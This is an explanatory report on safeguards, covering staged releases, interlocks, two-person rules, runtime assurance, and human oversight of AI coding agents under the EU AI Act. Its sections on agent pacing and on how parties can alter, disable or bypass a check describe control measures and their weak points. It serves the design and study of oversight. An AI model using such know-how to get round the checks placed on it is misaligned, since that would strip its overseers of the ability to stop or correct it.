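The breaker was probably not the only cause. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), some analysts expected more than 1 trillion yuan of shares to come onto the market. Hong Kong shares, which the breaker did not cover, also fell over the same days, by 7%, compared with 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen. The Chinese regulator said the breaker was not the main reason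 for the slump but had done more harm than good. The evidence fits both claims, but it can't show how much of the fall the breaker caused.

The American market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The World Federation of Exchanges studied these halts and found no sign of a magnet effect. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, Markets Media reports, and market conditions generally improved significantly afterwards, according to Global Trading. The federation represents exchanges, which operate these breakers and so have an interest in a favourable result.

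*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examined the same four halts with detailed trading data and found more mixed results. Prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But the halts increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market.

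Four halts in one month of one crisis are too few to be conclusive. The evidence supports setting thresholds far apart more strongly than it supports avoiding breakers altogether. A pause is also less likely to cause a rush if people expect to be able to act again soon.

### Staged release

Circuit breakers stop a process after something has gone wrong. A staged release limits how far a change can spread before anyone knows whether it is faulty. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, recommend four stages for software written by AI agents:

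1. Run the new version on recorded or simulated traffic.
2. Give it a copy of real traffic, without letting its output affect any user.
3. Release it to a small "canary" group, named after the birds that once warned miners of gas.
4. Extend it gradually to everyone else, with automatic health checks and a tested way to undo the change.

Krentsel and colleagues argue for the sequence from established engineering practice and do not test it. If a fault would eventually reach 8.5 million machines, as CrowdStrike's did, releasing the update to 1% of them first limits the fault to 85,000, provided it appears before the next stage begins.

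Suppose a company sends a change to 1% of these machines immediately, 10% after four hours and all of them after a day. It stops the release as soon as the fault appears.

| When the fault appears | Machines reached |
|---|---|
| Within four hours | 85,000 |
| After 10 hours | 850,000 |
| After 30 hours | 8.5 million |

CrowdStrike's fault belonged in the first row, since a machine crashed when it applied the new rule. Even a one-hour first stage would probably have been enough to catch it. A slow fault, such as one that gradually fills a disk, could get through all the stages unnoticed.

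A staged release can also only reveal a fault that has a chance to occur during the stages, and Knight's could not occur during its gradual installation. In a small organisation, an early stage may contain too few machines to reveal the fault. If a company has 1,000 machines and the fault crashes 1 in 20, a 1% stage contains only 10 machines, and there is a 60% chance that none of them will crash.

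The company also has to decide what happens if nobody reads the results. If the release moves to the next stage automatically when a timer runs out, people can stop it at each stage but don't have to approve it. Krentsel and colleagues want every alert to trigger a response chosen in advance, such as stopping or undoing the release. They also want operators to add measurements from an independent source to the health checks.

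The main drawback is delay. In the example, 90% of the machines wait a full day for the change. The wait hardly matters for a new feature, but a security update may be needed to stop an attack that is already under way.

### Cloudflare's two outages

On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, made many websites unavailable. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion article by a Cisco executive, traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The change caused duplicate results, which enlarged a configuration file for detecting automated visitors. The file exceeded the size limit of the proxy, the software that handles the traffic, and the proxy rejected it.

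Rejecting an oversized file was reasonable, but the proxy software could have kept using the previous one. The article therefore overstates the case when it presents this as a failure in which every part worked correctly. Any automatic limit needs a safe default for what happens after it rejects something.

The second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. It followed a configuration change Cloudflare made while protecting customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. The change reached the entire network within seconds.

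Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare had safeguards for new software that it did not apply to configuration. Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software, which would limit how many machines a fault reaches. It also promised to make its systems fall back on a working configuration when they receive a bad one, which would reduce the harm to each machine affected.

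### Deliberate pacing for AI agents

Staged release begins when software is finished, but an AI agent can make many decisions before then, each building on the last. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) propose controlling when the agent proceeds so that people can still influence its decisions. They distinguish speed, the amount of software produced in a given time, from pace, which is how that speed is distributed over time. For example, a team could let an agent work quickly for an hour and then have it wait before a decision that would be hard to reverse.

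In Reichel and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses an outside software component, then writes code and tests that depend on it. Rejecting the component after the work is finished may mean redoing much of that work, but a developer who steps in too early may not have enough information to judge the choice. Reichel and colleagues therefore don't recommend fixed checkpoints for every project, and they accept that monitoring or later review will sometimes be enough.

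The argument about timing is sound but limited, and nobody has tested the proposal. It is based on a review of 20 sources, eight of them academic, about why people deliberately slow down software development. The other 12 came from web searches for phrases such as "slow programming movement". In most of the sources, the writers assume that developers write the code themselves and think about it as they write. The sources give reasons to take time over software, but little evidence on when to interrupt an AI agent.

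The researchers plan to compare pauses before important decisions with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards. They would measure how well developers identify and influence an agent's decisions, and how much effort, delay and rework each approach involves.

Until such results exist, a rough calculation can at least identify what matters. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *h* the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake during a pause, and *R* the extra work if someone finds it only at the end. A pause that takes *c* minutes of a developer's attention saves time on average if

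*phR* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of an agent's major decisions are wrong, and each mistake discovered late wastes four hours. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes, each pause saves six minutes on average, slightly more than the five minutes a review takes. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused, the saving falls to about 1.6 minutes, less than the review takes.

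The calculation leaves out the agent's waiting time and any harm that rework can't repair, such as a leak of customers' data. Where such harm is possible, a pause may be worthwhile even if it nearly always wastes time. For ordinary coding decisions, a pause's value depends heavily on *h*, so a team would need to know how many mistakes its reviewers catch before deciding how often to interrupt the agent.

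## Separating the power to approve from the power to act

A hold point or an automatic stop protects only against people and programs that cannot switch it off. During the Amazon outage, engineers turned off an automatic safeguard because it was removing healthy equipment. That was the right decision, but someone with the same access and worse judgment could also have turned it off.

The step that approves an action and the step that carries it out are two checks only if different parties control them, even if a process diagram shows them as separate boxes. An administrator who can rewrite the approval rule, forge an approval, switch off the check or give the command by another route can cause the action alone.

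### Finding out who can cause an action

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, the security vendor's preprint of August 2026, turns this point into a method:

1. Name one specific action, such as the payment of a particular invoice.
2. List every route to it, including software updates, password recovery, maintenance modes and emergency overrides.
3. Write down which parties each route needs. People or machines under the same control count as one party.
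4. Cross out any group that contains a smaller group on the list.

*Req*(*w*) is the set of parties that route *w* needs. A group *X* can cause the action when *Req*(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one route *w*. The groups left after step 4 are the smallest that can do so.

Suppose a hospital's payment software releases money only after a finance officer and the treasurer each approve the payment with their own password. One administrator manages both the accounts and the software.

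| Route to the payment | Parties it needs |
|---|---|
| The officer and the treasurer both approve | Officer, treasurer |
| The officer approves, and the administrator resets the treasurer's password and uses it | Officer, administrator |
| The software's maker supplies an update that releases the payment, and the administrator installs it | Maker, administrator |
| The administrator resets both passwords and approves twice | Administrator |
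| The administrator removes the approval rule | Administrator |

Removing the larger groups that include the administrator leaves two: the officer with the treasurer, and the administrator alone. The hospital formally requires two parties to approve the payment, but the administrator can make it without anyone else.

The hospital could require the administrator and an outside firm to act together to reset a password or change the software. Every route on the list would then need at least two parties. Giving both powers to the firm would not help, because the firm could then make the payment alone.

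The preprint applies the method to several invented cases. In one, any two of three managers can approve a payment, but a single identity service can recover all their credentials, so whoever runs that service can supply both approvals. In another, an interlock blocks dangerous commands to a device. Diagnostic software could open a route around the interlock, or someone could force it to accept every command, and the component diagram looks the same in both situations.

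### Four ways to defeat a check

The preprint separates four questions about whether a party can defeat a check. Here they apply to a program that compares each dose with a stored maximum before an infusion pump starts.

| Question | How the check on the pump could fail |
|---|---|
| Can the party alter the rule? | A technician raises the stored maximum |
| Can the party satisfy the rule unaided? | The ordering software supplies the patient's weight, from which the check calculates the maximum |
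| Can the party disable the check? | An administrator switches off the comparison, and the pump still runs |
| Can the party bypass it? | A maintenance menu starts the pump without the comparison |

Answering one question does not settle the others. A hospital could send every command through the comparison and lock the comparison's rule, but the ordering software could still get a wrong dose accepted by supplying a false patient weight. Taking the weight from the bed's scale instead would make that harder.

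The preprint has not been peer reviewed. All three authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which funded the work and makes the signing system they analyse as their main case. In their model, producing a signature normally requires five separately controlled parts. One of these, a Linux computer, can replace the certificates that the system uses to check two of the others. Those two are then no longer needed, but the other three still are, so the Linux computer cannot produce a signature alone.

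This result is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to the company, but the source code is not public and nobody has independently reproduced the analysis. The model also assumes that the five parts are separate. More generally, the method cannot reveal a route that the analyst has forgotten, and it does not estimate how likely two parties are to collude. The basic procedure is still useful because finding even one missed route can show that a supposed check is not separate.

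Separate control also does not guarantee independent judgment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, defines independence by technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, which may make the same mistakes for both.

### Physical interlocks

A railway interlocking keeps a signal at red until the points, the movable rails that direct a train, are set for the train's route and no conflicting route is open. Britain made interlocking compulsory on passenger lines in 1889, after an accident near Armagh killed about 80 people. Deaths in train accidents fell over the following decades, but the same law also required better brakes and a system for keeping trains apart on the track, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to interlocking.

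The Therac-20 offers a closer comparison, because its separate circuits reduced the software error behind fatal Therac-25 overdoses to a nuisance.

An interlock can fail because of mistakes by the people who maintain it. In December 1988, three trains collided near Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people. A technician had left an old wire in place while rewiring the signals. The wire fed current into a circuit that should have been dead, so a signal failed to turn red when a train was ahead. A supervisor should have counted the wires independently, but nobody did.

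People also defeat interlocks when they believe the danger has passed. At an irradiation plant in Soreq, Israel, in 1990, one instrument indicated that the radioactive source was back in its shield while an alarm warned of high radiation. The operator trusted the instrument, bypassed the door's safety systems and went in. The source was still exposed, and he died about five weeks later.

Maintenance staff sometimes need to override an interlock, so designers cannot always eliminate overrides. They can make an override visible, have it expire, and require a second party to authorise it. At Soreq, a second person with a portable radiation meter might have determined which instrument was right.

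### Independent layers under IEC 61511

Chemical plants and refineries often have several safeguards against the same accident. IEC 61511 is the international standard for their safety instrumented systems, which use sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring a process to a safe state. Engineers commonly combine it with layer of protection analysis, in which a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, does not depend on the event that started the trouble or on the other layers, and can be tested.

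Suppose the control system on a fuel tank fails once in ten years and would then let the tank overflow. Operators fail to respond to the high-level alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of an overflow is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. But if all three use the same level gauge, and the gauge causes half of the control failures, those failures disable the alarm and the shut-off too. The tank would then overflow about once every 20 years. The plant would gain far more from a separate gauge for the shut-off than from a more reliable valve.

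IEC 61511 grades safety functions by their average chance of failing when needed. At the lowest safety integrity level, that chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the limits become ten times stricter with each of the three higher levels. If engineers count ordinary process control as a protection layer, the standard lets them claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it.

The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 had both a gauge and an independent high-level switch. The gauge had stuck, as it had 14 times in about three months, so the control room's alarms did not sound. The switch should then have stopped the flow, but it failed too. It needed a padlock to hold a test lever in position, and the people who installed and maintained it did not understand this. The resulting explosion injured 43 people. The two devices failed for different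 technical reasons, but poor maintenance and oversight had weakened both.

An update can undermine a safety layer, as happened at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In 2017 attackers reached the plant's safety controllers through the network and installed malicious code known as Triton. A physical key switch could have blocked the reprogramming, but it was set to allow it. The controllers then detected a fault and shut the plant down as designed, which exposed the attack, but the attackers had already gained the power to alter the safeguard.

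Evidence for the overall benefit of such designs is weaker than their precise failure targets suggest. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed about two decades of applied research on reusable safety designs, including monitoring and redundancy, and found a lack of research on how these designs strengthen the claim that a whole system is safe. Engineers can test how often a valve sticks, but they have almost no direct data on an accident they expect once in 10,000 years.

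### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, no single person can carry out a critical action. In the control centres for American Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers have to turn switches that are too far apart for one person to operate at the same time. Normally, a crew in another control centre must also send a launch command.

No unauthorised launch of these missiles is known, but that does not show how much the rule contributed, since the missiles also require codes and have other physical safeguards. The rule still clearly helps against a single malicious officer, who would need a willing partner.

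The advantage is smaller when both people are honest but misunderstand the situation in the same way. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the transaction, and all three believed that one setting in the software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, when they needed to change two more. Citibank recovered part of the money quickly but had to fight in court for about $500 million.

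Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving about 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Nurses nearly always did a double check when the hospital required one, but the second nurse worked independently in only about 1% of cases and usually already knew the first nurse's answer in the rest. The researchers found no significant link between required double checks and fewer errors. This is evidence against double checks as these nurses performed them, but independent checks were too rare to assess.

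The two people should therefore work out the answer separately before comparing results. For a drug dose, the second nurse would calculate the amount from the order and the patient's weight without seeing the first nurse's figure. This takes longer, so a hospital may have to reserve it for the most dangerous drugs.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller, which normally runs the system, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A monitor repeatedly checks the system's state and, if necessary, switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but they do not have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

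Suppose a complex program steers a warehouse robot, and the simple controller can only brake. If the robot travels at speed *v*, brakes at rate *a* and the monitor checks every Δ*t* seconds, the complex program may keep control only if the distance to an obstacle is at least

*v*Δ*t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared and a check every half second, this distance is 3 metres. The robot covers 1 metre before the next check and needs 2 metres to stop. If the robot is 2.5 metres away at a check, braking immediately still works, but braking at the next check would be too late. The calculation assumes that the robot does not speed up between checks and that the brakes act at once.

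The F-16 fighter's automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground works in a similar way. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began using it in 2014, and its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, for example, it recovered an aircraft whose student pilot had lost consciousness.

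These rescues are better evidence than an absence of crashes, because the recorded flight path shows where each aircraft was heading. The system still cannot avoid a tower missing from its map. It also relies on engineers being able to calculate the last safe moment to act, and nobody has a comparable formula for when an AI agent's half-finished code becomes dangerous.

A safeguard that can take control can also cause an accident. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, one of the Airbus A330's data units sent false angle-of-attack readings. The flight control computers twice pushed the nose down, in part to protect the aircraft from a stall that was not happening, and more than 100 people were injured. This protection was part of the main flight control system rather than a separate backup controller, but a backup that relies on one bad sensor has the same weakness.

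The complex system and its developers also should not be able to disable the simple system, the way Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking in the Tempe car.

### Why more safeguards can make a system less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could make the facilities less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design researcher Don Norman, summarises and endorses his argument. It applies to other added safeguards as well:

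- Safeguards can share a cause of failure. A new guard might be an insider who helps attackers get past all the others.
- People may do less when they expect others to do the work. A guard who thinks that a colleague is watching the gate may stop watching it.
- An organisation that feels better protected may take more risks, which can use up the added safety or more.

If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an insider, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* guards is an insider is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 1% for 10 guards and 5% for 50.

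Extra people add danger when each of them can do harm alone. If every guard has a key to the vault, each new guard is another person who could open it alone, but if opening it takes two guards, a lone insider cannot. Similarly, a hospital that lets more administrators reset passwords adds people who can defeat its payment approval. If each reset requires a second person's approval, an administrator would have to collude with someone to do so.

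Other accidents show the mechanisms Sagan described. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Several groups handled the missiles without doing the required checks, and the Air Force did not notice the error for about 36 hours. Each group may have relied on the others, though haste and poor discipline may also explain the missed checks. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA was partly reassured by the second rubber seal behind the first in each booster joint, but cold weather stiffened both.

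*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible under its assumptions, but not how often real guards behave that way.

Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added other possible harms, including damage to the guards' belief that they were valued members of a team. He cited interviews with guards as some evidence that such effects had occurred at American nuclear plants after regulators ordered tighter security. He stressed that these arguments do not rule out a benefit from more guards, as Sagan had acknowledged. Whether an added safeguard provides more protection than new risk depends on the design and on how people respond.

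### Removing the hazard instead

Dulac and colleagues favour removing hazards and simplifying designs. They rank redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Removing a hazard eliminates the need for a safeguard that could be neglected or fail together with another.

One hospital example is concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if someone injects it undiluted by mistake. Since the late 1990s, safety bodies have advised hospitals to remove the concentrate from ordinary wards and supply diluted solutions instead. A hospital could require two nurses to check every vial, but if the concentrate is not on the ward, even a tired or hurried nurse cannot pick it up.

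This avoids the problems Sagan described but creates others. The pharmacy has to supply the diluted drug in time, and intensive care may still need the concentrate. Removal can also shift the hazard elsewhere, since someone still has to dilute the drug. The case for removal is strongest when people on the spot rarely need the dangerous option. For example, an AI coding agent that never needs to delete a live database should not have the credentials to do so, which also leaves its user with one less request to approve.

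Dulac and colleagues list interlocks among the better alternatives to redundancy, yet an interlock adds parts that people must maintain and may bypass. A simple mechanical interlock with one clear condition probably has more of the advantages of simplification than a programmable one that receives updates over a network.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

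The European Commission's *Article 14* lists some of the powers overseers need, as appropriate to the system. They must be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. A stop button that cuts power to a robot holding a patient might not meet the last condition. The article does not cover who else could alter or disable these controls, although the AI Act has separate rules on cybersecurity.

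A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in crowds. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The confirmation is therefore a hold point rather than a veto window. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

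The two people need not be fully independent. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They could also make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred image beside the same suggested match.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July, days before many of the duties were due to begin.

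| High-risk AI systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, credit assessment and biometric identification | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

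Regulators will also have to decide how to judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options that range from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that two people signed off each match, but would have to plant false matches to find out how often they reject them.
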